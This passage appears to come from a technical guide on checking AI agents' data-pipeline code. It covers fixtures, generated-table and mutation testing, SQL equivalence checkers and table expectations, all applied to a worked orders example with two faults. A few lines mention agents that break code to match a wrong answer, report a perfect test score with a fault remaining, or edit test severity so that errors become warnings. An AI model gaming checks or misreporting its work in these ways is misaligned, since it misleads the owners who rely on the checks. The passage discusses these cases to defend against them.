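Another rule concerns joins. In one benchmark task, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. A baseline agent joined the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the database paired every row in one table with every row in the other and returned 5 × 5 = 25 rows. The query succeeded and the table looked well formed. On the same task, RADAR detected that both inputs had several rows and that the join had no pairing condition. It rejected the query and required either a condition or an explicit statement that the agent wanted every combination. The agent then paired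 the entries by rank.

When a query runs but returns nothing, RADAR examines the filter values and join keys and reports what it finds alongside the empty result. The agent decides what to do, since an empty result can be correct. RADAR can also ask a language model to repair SQL that fails to run, but it rejects any repair that reads from different source tables.

### What RADAR caught and what it missed

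Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with six other agents on 1,054 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for every agent. RADAR had the highest overall score on each of the three benchmarks, although DS-STAR did better on the easy tasks in one benchmark.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors as a share of substantive deliveries | 41.8% | 28.1% |
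| Wrong transformation, share of deliveries | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of deliveries | 17.6% | 15.6% |

RADAR removed most of the transformation errors, such as the join that produced 25 rows. It barely reduced errors of scope or selection, where the agent uses the wrong source or includes the wrong records, and these now account for more than half of RADAR's silent errors. This is to be expected from the rules, because a missing join condition is visible in the query, but whether a group of customers belongs in the answer depends on the question.

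The checks were responsible for only part of the improvement. Without runtime validation, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. Without the initial exploration of the files, they rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made. Giving the agent good information about the data was therefore at least as useful as checking its operations. Removing runtime validation also disabled the feedback and the automatic repairs, so that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting queries.

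The counts come from the researchers' own audit, which assigned each error one main category. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so the counts may miss errors in partly correct answers. The difference between the two categories is still large enough to be informative.

### Why both faults pass the type checks

Both faults produce well-formed tables, so neither violates a type declaration, and RADAR's rules wouldn't reject either one.

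| Check | Fault 1, duplicated customers | Fault 2, missing partial refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Columns, types and nullability | Pass | Pass |
| Primary key on Snowflake | Pass, because Snowflake doesn't enforce it | Pass |
| Primary key on Postgres | Reject | Pass |
| RADAR's join rule | Pass, because the join does have a key, the customer number | Pass |
| RADAR's filter rule | Pass | Pass, because "completed" is a real status |

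RADAR would at least record that the join in Fault 1 turned 1,000,000 rows into 1,010,000, and an attentive agent might notice.

Bauplan's contracts can also list a column's permitted values. An owner could allow only "completed" and "partially refunded" as statuses in `clean_orders`, and the worker would reject a table containing a cancelled order. It would still accept the table from Fault 2, where every order is "completed", because the permitted values don't all have to appear.

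## Testing the transformation code on small and generated tables

An owner can run the code on tables small enough to work out the right answer by hand, and so find faults that the type checks miss.

### A fixture of six rows

A fixture is a set of hand-made input rows stored with the exact output the code should produce from them. For the orders pipeline, three customer records and three orders are enough to expose both faults. Customer 2 appears twice because they moved from Madrid to Seville.

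| `customer_id` | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lyon | France |
| 2 | Madrid | Spain |
| 2 | Seville | Spain |

| `order_id` | `customer_id` | Date | Status | Amount after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | May 5 | completed | $10 |
| 102 | 2 | May 5 | completed | $30 |
| 103 | 1 | May 6 | partially refunded | $90 |

The owner loads these rows onto a throwaway branch, runs the agent's code there and compares the output with the first line of the next table.

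| Version | Orders in `clean_orders` | Revenue, May 5 | Revenue, May 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 101, 102, 103 | $40 | $90 |
| Fault 1 | 101, 102, 102, 103 | $70 | $90 |
| Fault 2 | 101, 102 | $40 | No row |
| Both faults | 101, 102, 102 | $70 | No row |

With both faults, `clean_orders` still has the correct three rows, so a test that only counted rows would pass. Each order's amount is three times the previous one, so every combination of missing and doubled orders gives a different total.

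The comparison also has to count repeated rows. `clean_orders` keeps the country but not the city, so the two rows for order 102 are identical. *SpotIt* (2025) describes the test researchers normally use to grade programs that turn questions into SQL. The test checks only whether every row in one result also appears in the other, so the faulty `clean_orders` from Fault 1 passes.

A fixture can include cases that production doesn't contain today. Even if the customer table had no duplicates this month, the fixture would show that the join can't handle them. But it covers only the cases somebody thought of. The mistakes in the ELT-Bench audit suggest more rows to add, such as two films tied for the highest cost or a country spelled two ways. An incremental pipeline also needs a test that delivers order 102 twice and checks that the second delivery doesn't change the tables.

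### When a model supplies the expected answer

A large pipeline needs many fixtures, which a language model could write. *Data Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, which generates a few artificial tables with the structure, value ranges and edge cases of the real ones and runs the new pipeline on them. It then compares the output with a reference answer, which comes either from a model's step-by-step reasoning about the request or from a person's description of what should happen. In the paper's data science agent, a model answers the question directly from a sample, and the system treats that answer as correct. If the pipeline's output differs, the agent receives a list of what is missing and what shouldn't be there.

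Comparing the code's output with an expected answer can still catch slips when the same model wrote both, because writing a join is a different task from listing three orders by hand. A model working through the fixture would probably list order 102 once, which would expose Fault 1. This could be valuable, since wrong joins were common in the ELT-Bench audit. But the comparison exposes the fault only if the artificial customer table contains a duplicate, and a model that wrote the join as if customer numbers were unique may well generate unique ones.

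The comparison rarely catches Fault 2, because a model that takes "valid" to mean "completed" will leave order 103 out of both the code and the expected answer. Repeated runs of an agent can share a misreading in the same way. The model can also get the expected answer wrong when the code is right, and the agent may then break the code to match it.

Li and colleagues found that their system did worse without its feedback components, especially on questions with long chains of reasoning. They removed several checks at once, so the result doesn't show how much this check helps.

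It is safer to have the model propose the input rows and the owner fill in the expected output. The model's rows may include awkward cases the owner would miss, and the owner can decide in seconds whether order 103 counts.

The same system also translates the finished pipeline back into a plain sentence and compares the sentence with the original request, using either a numerical similarity score or a model's judgment. In Li and colleagues' example, the request is for the average spending of customers who spent more than $1,000 on food last month. A pipeline that used total spending instead of food spending would produce a noticeably different sentence.

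For Fault 2, the sentence might be "keep the completed orders and add up their amounts by day". That is close to "daily revenue from valid orders", so a model with the same misreading would mark it as a match. The translation is more useful to an owner, who may well notice the word "completed". It wouldn't help with Fault 1, because "add each customer's country to the order" describes both the faulty join and a correct one.

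### Rules that hold for every table

Property-based testing runs the code on hundreds of small, randomly generated tables and checks that a rule holds for each one, so it doesn't need an exact answer for every table. For `clean_orders`, the rule could be that every completed or partially refunded order appears exactly once and no other order appears. This rule can expose both faults, but the owner has to write it, because an agent with the usual misreading would write "every completed order" instead.

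The result also depends on the generator. If it puts five customer records in each table and picks each customer number at random from 1 to 10, about 70% of the tables will contain a repeated number. If it picks from 1 to 1,000,000, only about one table in 100,000 will, so a thousand runs will probably never test Fault 1. The generator also has to produce every status that occurs in production.

When the rule fails, most testing tools shrink the table by removing rows and simplifying values as long as the failure persists. For Fault 1, this would leave one order and one customer with two records, which is much easier to understand than 50 random rows.

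*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) uses this kind of search to find out whether two SQL queries can return different results. In one example, the first query returns only employees with a matching department record, and the second returns every employee. The program generated small databases until it found one where the results differed, then shrank that database in four steps to one employee and no departments.

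Random tables can miss errors at boundary values. The conditions "more than 100" and "100 or more" give different results only if the table has a row where the value is exactly 100 and all the query's other conditions are met. If the generator picks amounts to the cent between $0 and $1,000, it will produce $100.00 about once in 100,000 tries. Having the generator pick often from a list of boundary values can address this.

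### Changing the input in a known way

Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the same code. The owner changes the input between runs in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. The owner doesn't need to know the correct output for either run, so the method also works on tables too large to check by hand.

| Change to the input | Expected effect | A mistake it can expose |
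|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows of both tables | None | The code keeps the "first" record for each customer without sorting |
| Add a customer with a new number and no orders | None | The join pairs every order with every customer |
| Run each day's orders separately, with the full customer table, and add up the results | The sum equals the revenue from one run on all the orders | The code treats a customer's second purchase of the same amount as a duplicate and drops it |

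None of these relations can expose Fault 1 or Fault 2. The faulty join doubles the same orders in both runs, and the faulty filter drops the same orders from both, so the results stay consistent. Shuffling becomes useful once an agent tries to repair Fault 1. If the repaired code keeps only the first record it finds for each customer, and a customer has moved from Spain to Italy, the country in `clean_orders` will depend on row order.

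The owner can design a relation for each of the two faults. For Fault 1, giving an existing customer a second record should leave revenue unchanged. In the fixture, a second record for customer 1 would make the faulty code repeat orders 101 and 103, raising revenue by $100. For Fault 2, the owner can refund $5 of order 101 and change its status to "partially refunded". Revenue should fall by $5, but the faulty filter drops the whole order and revenue falls by $10.

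A relation must hold for correct code, or the test will raise false alarms. Adding up daily results gives the right total for revenue but not for the number of different customers, because someone who buys on two days is counted twice. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digit, so the comparison needs a small tolerance.

### Planting faults to measure the tests

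Tests can all pass and still check very little. Mutation testing helps measure how thorough they are, as it does for verifiers. A program makes one small change to the code, runs the tests, records whether any fail, then undoes the change and tries another. Each changed version of the code is called a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

Suppose the query below is the correct one for `clean_orders`, and an earlier step has reduced the customer table to one record per customer. A second query adds up the amounts for each day.

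```sql
SELECT o.order_id, o.order_date, c.country, o.amount
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN customers_deduplicated c
  ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.status IN ('completed', 'partially refunded')
```

| Mutant | Does the six-row fixture fail? |
|---|---|
| Join to the original customer table | Yes, order 102 appears twice |
| Remove "partially refunded" from the list | Yes, order 103 is missing |
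| Take each day's largest amount instead of the sum | Yes, May 5 shows $30 instead of $40 |
| Delete the `WHERE` line | No, because the fixture has no cancelled order |
| Change `LEFT JOIN` to `INNER JOIN`, which drops orders without a customer record | No, because every order has one |

The fixture catches three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. Adding a cancelled order would expose the missing filter, and adding a completed order from customer 3, who has no record, would expose the changed join. With both rows, the fixture catches all five mutants.

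Some mutants are harmless. If the database guaranteed that every order had a customer record, the two joins would return the same rows, and no test with a valid fixture would pass on one and fail on the other. Somebody has to review the surviving mutants and decide which ones matter.

A high score also doesn't show that the code is right, because it measures only whether the tests would fail if the existing code were changed. If neither the agent's query nor its fixture accounts for partially refunded orders, the agent could report a perfect score with Fault 2 still in the code.

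### When a rewrite should change nothing

Sometimes the agent's job is to change the code without changing its results, for example to speed up a slow query. The old query's output on any input can then serve as the expected answer for the new one. That output will include any mistakes the old query makes, so this approach is unsuitable when the agent is supposed to fix Fault 1.

The simplest test of a rewritten query is to run it and the original on the same database. Narasayya and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, tried this at Microsoft with 118 queries from real companies' databases and 224 from public benchmarks. About 32% of the language models' rewrites returned different results from the originals. For the rest, they note that matching results on one database don't prove that the two queries return the same result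 on every possible database.

Empty cells make it hard to judge by eye whether two queries are equivalent. Suppose the step that removes test orders keeps each order whose customer number is `NOT IN` a list of test accounts, and an agent rewrites it to keep each order for which no matching test account exists (`NOT EXISTS`). The two versions return the same orders as long as no customer number is empty. But SQL treats any comparison with an empty cell, called a null, as unknown. If one test account has no number, the database can't establish that any order's customer number differs from every entry in the list. A filter keeps only rows whose condition is true, so the first version returns no orders, while the second still works.

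Duplicates cause similar surprises. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) compares a query that lists each distinct name among a shop's VIP customers with one that lists every VIP customer's name, including repeats. The results differ only when two VIP customers share a name, so a test with a single customer can't distinguish the queries.

### Bounded checkers and provers

No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether the two are equivalent, so a checker has to limit either the size of the databases it considers or the kinds of query it accepts.

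He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, limit the size. The user supplies two queries, the table definitions, any constraints and a maximum number of rows per table. VeriEQL then works as follows:

1. It creates tables whose cells are unknowns, like the *x* in an equation, and lets each row be present or absent.
2. It turns the constraints and both queries into logical formulas about those unknowns.
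3. It asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, for a database on which the two results differ.

If the solver finds a database on which the queries return different results, the queries are not equivalent, and the user gets that database as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the queries agree on every database up to the size limit.

VeriEQL handles sorting, grouping, outer joins, `CASE` and `NOT IN`. It follows SQL's rules for nulls and counts duplicate rows. Its developers tested it on 24,455 pairs of queries, more than 20,000 of them from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. It settled 77% of the pairs. In one exercise about recommending pages that a user's friends like, it found that two answers differ when the user has no friends, because one returns nothing and the other returns empty rows.

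Owners can easily read too much into a search that finds no difference. According to *Few Rows Tell Them Apart*, in one set, a fifth of the query pairs that VeriEQL's evaluation reported as "checked" are not equivalent, and two of those differ only on databases with over a thousand rows. Gadgil and colleagues give an example of two queries for weather stations that had more than 150 rainy days in a year. At the size they had configured, no station could have that many rows, so both queries always returned nothing and a bounded checker reported them equivalent.

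For some queries, *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves how large the search has to be. If two such queries differ at all, they differ on a database with at most

2^*w* × |*Q*|

rows, where |*Q*| is the number of times the larger query refers to a table. The exponent *w* is the largest number of columns in any one of those references whose different values add extra copies of a row to the result. The VIP queries refer to one table once, and only the customer number adds copies, so the limit is 2¹ × 1 = 2 rows. A search up to that size is then a complete proof. The result covers queries that join tables and keep rows meeting every one of several conditions. It doesn't cover the orders pipeline, where the filter accepts either of two statuses and `daily_revenue` adds up amounts.

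The owner should give VeriEQL only constraints that the database enforces or that a check on the table has confirmed. If the owner declares `customer_id` a primary key, VeriEQL will exclude every database with a duplicated customer, so it could accept a rewrite that drops the deduplication step (Fault 1).

Provers such as SQLSolver and QED instead limit the kinds of query they handle, and their proofs hold for databases of any size. *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (2024) described SQLSolver as the best of these tools at the time. SQLSolver counts duplicates and reduces the comparison of two queries to arithmetic on whole numbers. According to Gadgil and colleagues, it only approximates the product of two columns, so it may fail to prove a rewrite correct if the rewrite depends on multiplying price by quantity. They also report that QED treats an average as an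 opaque symbol and can't prove that it equals the sum divided by the count.

### Proofs written with language models

SeQLean translates both queries into Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks mathematical proofs. It first searches for a counterexample and tries to prove automatically that the queries are equivalent. If neither works, a language model gets up to five attempts to write a proof or suggest a counterexample. Lean checks each attempt, so nobody has to trust the author of the proof, as in Necula's proof-carrying code.

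Gadgil and colleagues tried SeQLean on two standard collections of query pairs. It settled 112 of 397 pairs in one (28%) and 42 of 64 in the other (66%). The language model contributed little, adding three proofs and seven counterexamples across both collections.

Lean guarantees only that the proof is correct for SeQLean's model of SQL. On the larger collection, SeQLean also produced 15 counterexamples, none of them for the four pairs known to differ. Gadgil and colleagues attributed all 15 to how they had modelled SQL and discarded them.

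The model also ignores repeated rows. Gadgil and colleagues defend this by arguing that keys usually prevent duplicates in stored tables. That may be reasonable for source tables, but a join can create duplicates from tables that have none. SeQLean can't distinguish a `clean_orders` table that lists order 102 twice from one that lists it once, so it is a poor choice for finding Fault 1.

Another proposed use for SeQLean is to have a model translate one request into SQL twice, then try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. The reasoning is that two wrong translations are unlikely to be wrong in exactly the same way. The shared misreadings described earlier make this doubtful, since both versions could easily leave out partial refunds.

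### How much of a real pipeline the checkers cover

These tools cover much less of the SQL that language models write for real databases. *ReSequel* (2026) found that checkers such as SQLSolver don't support most of the queries its models generated. Narasayya and Chaudhuri found that existing checkers couldn't verify any rewrites of the queries in TPC-DS, a standard benchmark of analytical queries.

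They had more success using the database's own optimizer, which looks for faster ways to run a query and has many rules for rewriting it without changing its meaning. Their program, QO-Verify, collects the forms that Microsoft SQL Server can derive from the old query and from the new one. If any form appears in both collections, the queries are equivalent. Otherwise, the program returns "unknown".

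QO-Verify confirmed 37% of the rewrites, in a median time of about 1.2 seconds. If that figure and the 32% that gave different results are shares of the same set of rewrites, just under a third matched on the test database but remain unproven. The method also assumes that the optimizer's rules are correct, which isn't guaranteed. VeriEQL has found serious bugs in MySQL and in Apache Calcite, a widely used library for optimizing queries.

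SeQLean has proved some pairs of long queries equivalent, including one that reads 30 daily tables, in about 90 seconds on a laptop. But the two versions of that query differed only in the names of some intermediate results. Gadgil and colleagues chose the handful of examples themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how often the method would work on a substantial rewrite.

For this reason, Long, Gao and colleagues (2026) fall back on running the queries in *SQL-RewriteBench*. They judge whether a rewrite is correct by comparing its results with the original query's on a test database, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Of the benchmark's 180 cases, 48 focus on traps such as nulls, duplicates and outer joins.

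A checker is still worth trying when an agent has rewritten a single SQL query, because a counterexample shows what went wrong and a proof covers data that hasn't arrived yet. If the checker returns "unknown", the owner can run the old and new queries on a few thousand small generated tables that include nulls and duplicates, then on the full production data, and compare the results. These checkers all compare SQL queries, so of these options, only running both versions works for a step written in Python.

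## Writing expectations on table contents

Tests on small tables show how the code behaves, but the owner also has to check the million rows it produced from real data. An expectation is an executable statement about a table's contents, such as "no order number repeats". The owner writes it once, and the verifier can run it on every branch.

### From testing code to testing data

*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) applies unit testing, which programmers have long used on code, to tables. It describes Deequ, an open-source library built at Amazon that runs on Apache Spark, a system for spreading large computations over many machines. The user declares the conditions a table should meet. Deequ works out which measurements it needs, takes them, and reports each failed condition with the value that made it fail.

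Many of these measurements are simple fractions. For a table with *N* rows:

- completeness = rows with a value in the column / *N*
- compliance = rows that satisfy a given condition / *N*
- uniqueness = values that occur exactly once / distinct values

With Fault 1, `clean_orders` contains 1,000,000 distinct order numbers, of which 990,000 occur only once, so the uniqueness of `order_id` is 0.99. The table's owner would reject it if they require a uniqueness of exactly 1, but accept it if they tolerate 1% of order numbers being repeated.

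A year later, Google researchers Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that errors in the data a model learns from can cancel out any gain from better training. Their work accompanies TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool that also compares whole distributions. According to TensorFlow's documentation, it can compare data from consecutive days and warn the user when the difference exceeds a chosen limit.

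Owners can choose from several tools. Great Expectations is a Python library of ready-made checks for databases, Spark and smaller tables. In dbt, a data test is a SQL query that looks for rows that break a rule, and it passes if it finds none. dbt Labs' *Add data tests to your DAG* describes four built-in tests for repeated values, empty cells, permitted values and references to another table. Some platforms also let an owner attach expectations to a table's definition. Databricks expectations apply to single records, and Databricks' *Expectation recommendations and advanced patterns* uses a separate "validation table" that reads the other tables to check row counts and repeated keys. These validation checks, like Dagster's, run only after the table under test exists, so they belong on a branch.

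Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Data Quality Tools*, compared three open-source tools (Great Expectations, Deequ and Evidently) with three commercial ones:

| Capability | Great Expectations, Evidently | Deequ | Informatica, Experian, Ataccama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for one column | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules joined with "and" or "or" | Only with the user's own code | Yes | Yes |
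| Exact duplicates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near-duplicates, such as a misspelled surname | No | No | Yes |
| Combining rule results into one score | No | No | Yes, in fixed ways |
| A measure of confidence in a result | No | No | Only for duplicates |

None of the six uses a language model to check the data itself, for example to notice a well-formed value that makes no sense. Rehberger and colleagues worked from public documentation and did not run the tools, so the comparison covers the features vendors advertise, not how well they work. It also leaves out dbt and platform features such as Databricks' expectations. For the orders pipeline, the cheaper tools are enough. The duplicated customers share a customer number, so an exact search finds them. If the shop had given a customer a new number after a move, only a near-duplicate search would connect the two records, but then the join wouldn't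 repeat any orders.

### The full set for the orders pipeline

Suppose `clean_orders` keeps each order's status, amount charged and amount refunded, and `orders` is the source table after an earlier step has removed test orders. The table below lists at least one expectation of each kind and its result for each fault.

| Kind | Expectation | Fault 1 | Fault 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row count | `COUNT(*) BETWEEN 950000 AND 1050000` | Pass | Pass |
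| Completeness | `order_id IS NOT NULL`, and the same for date, status and amount | Pass | Pass |
| Uniqueness of the key | `COUNT(*) = COUNT(DISTINCT order_id)` | Reject | Pass |
| Allowed values | `status IN ('completed', 'partially refunded')` | Pass | Pass |
| Range | `amount BETWEEN 0 AND 10000` | Pass | Pass |
| Rule across columns | `amount = charged - refunded` | Pass | Pass |
| Reference to the source | Every order in `clean_orders` is in `orders` | Pass | Pass |
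| Reference from the source | Every valid order in `orders` is in `clean_orders` | Pass | Reject |
| Freshness | `MAX(order_date) >= CURRENT_DATE - 1` | Pass | Pass |
| Distribution | No status's share differs from last year's by more than 0.01 | Pass | Reject |
| Total | `SUM(amount)` is within 0.1% of finance's figure | Reject | Reject |

The type checks from the contract also pass for both faults. The row count check passes because the faults change the count by 1% and 2%, within the 5% tolerance. A tolerance of 0.5% would catch both, but an owner can rarely predict next year's orders that precisely. Only a uniqueness check or a comparison with a total from an independent source exposes Fault 1.

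No rule that examines one row at a time can expose Fault 2, however elaborate it is. Every row in the correct table satisfies the rule, or it would raise a false alarm. Fault 2 only removes rows, so every row that is left also satisfies it. Uniqueness has the same blind spot, since removing rows never creates a duplicate. The owner needs an expectation that something must be present, such as this query for the orders that should have survived:

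```sql
SELECT o.order_id
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN clean_orders c ON c.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.status IN ('completed', 'partially refunded')
  AND c.order_id IS NULL
```

This check returns no orders for the correct table and 20,000 for Fault 2, but it catches the fault only because the owner wrote "partially refunded" into it. An allowed-values test on the source table also helps. It fails if the shop introduces a new status, such as "exchanged", so the owner can decide whether those orders count before the filter silently drops them.

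The expectations for `daily_revenue` are shorter. The last one applies to each day separately:

```sql
COUNT(*) = COUNT(DISTINCT day)             -- one row per day
COUNT(*) = MAX(day) - MIN(day) + 1         -- no day is missing
COUNT(*) = COUNT(revenue)                  -- no empty revenue
MIN(revenue) >= 0
MAX(day) >= CURRENT_DATE - 1
ABS(SUM(revenue) - (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM clean_orders)) < 0.01
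ABS(revenue - 137000) <= 3 * 8000          -- limit from past days
```

Both faults pass all of these because `daily_revenue` correctly adds up the wrong orders. The comparison with `clean_orders` is meant to catch the half-finished runs described earlier.

An allowed value can also be wrong. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a product whose colour column contains "blue" when the product is red. Expectations on the table can't detect this error without something else to compare the value with.

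### Measuring a change in distribution

For columns with categories, TensorFlow Data Validation measures change with the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any one category's share. If *pᵢ* is the old share of category *i* and *qᵢ* is the new one, then

distance = maxᵢ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Suppose the retailer sells in three countries, and one day Italy's orders fail to load:

| Country | Share yesterday | Share today | Difference |
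|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Spain | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Italy | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.200 |

The distance is 0.2. The default limit for this kind of check in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is 0.3, according to Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*, so a whole country could disappear without triggering an alarm. When one group disappears and the others don't change, the distance equals the share that group used to have, so the default can't detect the loss of any group smaller than 30% of the table. Fault 2 gives a distance of only 0.02, because partially refunded orders go from 2% of the table to none.

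A much lower limit, such as 0.01, works well on a full year of orders but causes some false alarms on single days. The retailer receives about 2,740 orders a day. If 2% of them are partially refunded on average, that share will differ by more than 0.01 between consecutive days about three times a year by chance alone.

Significance tests have the opposite problem on large tables. With a million rows, the common chi-square test can flag a change in the mix of countries that is real but far too small to matter. *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, from the makers of the NannyML model-monitoring library, warns that the test's result depends on sample size and that it can produce false positives.

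### Limits based on past values

When no rule gives the right value, the owner can compare a new figure with past values. In an example by Schelter and colleagues, Deequ keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the number of new records. It issues a warning when a batch's count is more than three standard deviations from the mean and an error when it is more than four.

Suppose the retailer's daily revenue averages $137,000 with a standard deviation of $8,000. A three-sigma limit allows any daily total from $113,000 to $161,000. Fault 2 lowers an average day's revenue by 2%, which is $2,740 or about 0.34 standard deviations. Fault 1 raises it by half as much. The owner would need to average about 77 days of revenue before the expected loss from Fault 2 equalled three standard errors, and by then ordinary growth could have hidden it.

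The daily count of partially refunded orders detects Fault 2 much better than the grand total does. The retailer has about 55 such orders a day, and if they arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 7. Fault 2 reduces the count to zero on the first day, which is more than seven standard deviations below normal. The owner should therefore set limits on counts by status, country and payment method as well as on the grand total.

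Part of the $8,000 standard deviation may come from a weekly pattern. If weekdays average $133,000 and weekend days $147,000, the overall average is still $137,000, but the standard deviation among days of the same kind is only about $4,900. Separate limits for weekdays and weekends can therefore be much tighter, though Fault 2 is still only 0.56 standard deviations.

**Trend.** A growing business's numbers eventually exceed any fixed limit. Deequ lets the user apply differencing first, which means checking the change since an earlier value. Comparing each day with the same day last week removes steady growth and most of the weekly pattern. But a permanent loss shows up for only one week, because after that both weeks being compared are faulty and the change looks normal. Faulty days also distort a running mean, so the owner should remove rejected runs from the history.

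**Small groups.** Suppose a country averages four orders a day, with a standard deviation of 2. The lower three-sigma limit is minus two orders, so a day with no orders passes. An alarm at zero wouldn't help much, because chance alone would produce about seven such days a year. Checking weekly totals solves this, because the average is then 28 with a standard deviation of about 5.3, and a week without orders is far below the lower limit.

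Checking more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If 50 countries each have a daily three-sigma limit and the counts are roughly normal, the owner will get about one false alarm a week. At four sigma, it's about one a year.

### Warn, set rows aside or stop

An owner also has to decide what happens when an expectation fails. A broken rule, such as a repeated order number, is a good reason to stop the run. But unusual records can be correct, as Foorthuis points out in *Data Quality Assessments* (2026). An unusual figure may be the result of a successful sale, so it usually calls for a warning and a person to look at it.

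In dbt, the owner can set separate limits for warnings and errors. dbt Labs' *severity, error_if, and warn_if* includes a uniqueness test that gives a warning above 10 failures and an error above 1,000. With those limits, Fault 1 gives an error on the full `clean_orders`, where it causes 10,000 failures, but only a warning on a single day's orders, where it causes about 27. The error limit for a key should be zero. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these settings, because if it changes a test's severity to `warn`, dbt ignores the error limit.

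When a test returns an error during `dbt build`, dbt doesn't run the downstream models, as Vermorel explains in *dbt Test Severity and Performance Tuning*. A repeated key in `clean_orders` would therefore keep dbt from rebuilding `daily_revenue`.

Databricks offers three actions for a record that fails an expectation. "Warn" writes it to the table anyway, "drop" leaves it out and adds it to a count of dropped records, and "fail" stops the update. Dropping records can seriously distort totals. Microsoft's *Lab 09*, a training exercise, notes that when the platform can't convert text to the requested type, it returns an empty cell instead of an error. The exercise uses this behaviour to find and drop invalid records.

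Suppose the shop's system starts writing large amounts with a comma, as in "1,500.00", and the conversion fails for them. If there are 2,000 such orders a year, averaging $1,500, the platform drops 0.2% of the rows and 6% of the revenue, and the year's total falls from $50.0 million to $47.0 million. No remaining row has an empty or negative amount, the row count is well within 5%, and `daily_revenue` still matches `clean_orders`. The loss shows up only in a count of dropped records that nobody in finance reads.

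Setting the rows aside in a quarantine table is safer, because someone can repair them later. The owner then needs to check that the rows in `clean_orders` and in quarantine together equal the valid rows in the source, and that the quarantine stays below a limit. A limit of 1% of rows would miss the commas, so for a column that feeds a total, the owner should reject the branch if even one amount is unreadable. The quarantine table should also keep the original text, because the converted amount is empty and nobody could add it up.

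Stopping the update when an expectation fails protects the table but leaves the owner with less information, because the platform records no metrics for that expectation, according to Databricks' *Manage data quality with pipeline expectations*. Databricks also notes that one failed flow doesn't stop others running in parallel, so some tables may be newer than others. On an isolated branch, the owner can set every expectation to "warn", let the run finish, and have the verifier reject the branch if any expectation failed. The owner then gets a complete list of failures without exposing readers to the bad data.

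Some agent systems delete the work they reject. In *VDSAgents* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent that cleans data runs tests for missing values, lost data and duplicates. If a test fails, the system removes the cleaned table and the code that produced it. It retries up to three times by default, then asks for human help or returns to its original plan. Deletion keeps rejected tables out of later steps, but it also destroys evidence that keeping the failed run's branch would preserve.

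### Checks on large tables

Every check that reads the table costs money. Deequ reduces this cost by taking all the measurements that need only a running count or sum in one pass, including those for completeness, ranges and allowed values. Checking uniqueness takes more computation because the machines have to bring equal order numbers together before counting them. In Schelter and colleagues' tests, running time rose in proportion to the number of records, up to 120 million.

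Deequ can also estimate the number of distinct values from a small summary of the column. The estimate is accurate enough for many purposes, but not for checking a key. If it can be off by 2%, the owner can't distinguish 1,000,000 distinct order numbers from 1,010,000, and Fault 1 passes the check.

For tables that only grow, an incremental check avoids reading old rows again. Deequ saves the intermediate counts and adds those of each new batch. If *A* of the *N* old rows and *a* of the *n* new rows have a country, then

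completeness = (*A* + *a*) / (*N* + *n*)

The owner should also check the new batch separately. Suppose 999,000 of the first 1,000,000 orders have a country, and then 3,000 more orders arrive, of which only 2,400 have one. Completeness for the whole table falls only from 99.90% to 99.84%, but completeness for the batch is 80%. Deequ's incremental checks return both figures.

A uniqueness check has to compare each new batch with earlier ones, because a payment system can resend yesterday's orders in a batch that has no repeats within it. This means saving a count for every order number, and since order numbers are a key, the saved counts take up about as many rows as the table itself.

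Schelter and colleagues limit their incremental method to tables where nobody changes or deletes old rows. An agent that rewrites `clean_orders` breaks that condition, and the saved counts no longer match the table. The owner should recheck the whole table when the code changes and use incremental checks for the daily runs between changes.

### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

A check can pass because it had nothing to examine. All four of dbt's built-in tests pass on an empty table, since an empty table has no row that breaks a rule. A check on the total can pass too. In SQL, the sum of no rows is null, so this query returns nothing, which dbt counts as success:

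```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS total
FROM clean_orders
HAVING ABS(SUM(amount) - 50000000) > 50000
```

A minimum row count, such as the 950,000 in the table of expectations, guards against missing rows. This check should run first, and a failure should stop the remaining checks. An incremental pipeline also needs a minimum for each new batch, because last year's million rows would satisfy the table's minimum even on a day when no orders arrived.

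A filter inside the check can cause the same problem in a full table. Suppose the owner wants every partially refunded order to have a refund above zero, but writes the status with an underscore:

```sql
SELECT order_id
FROM clean_orders
WHERE status = 'partially_refunded'
  AND refunded <= 0
```

No order has that status, so the query never finds a violation. dbt Labs' *Data test configurations* lists a `where` setting that restricts a test to some of the rows, often to save money, and it carries the same risk. A test limited to today's orders has no rows to check if it runs just after midnight. A second query can guard against this by counting the rows the filter selects and failing if there are none. In the orders pipeline, that query would also expose Fault 2 once the owner corrected the spelling, because there would be no partially refunded orders left to count.

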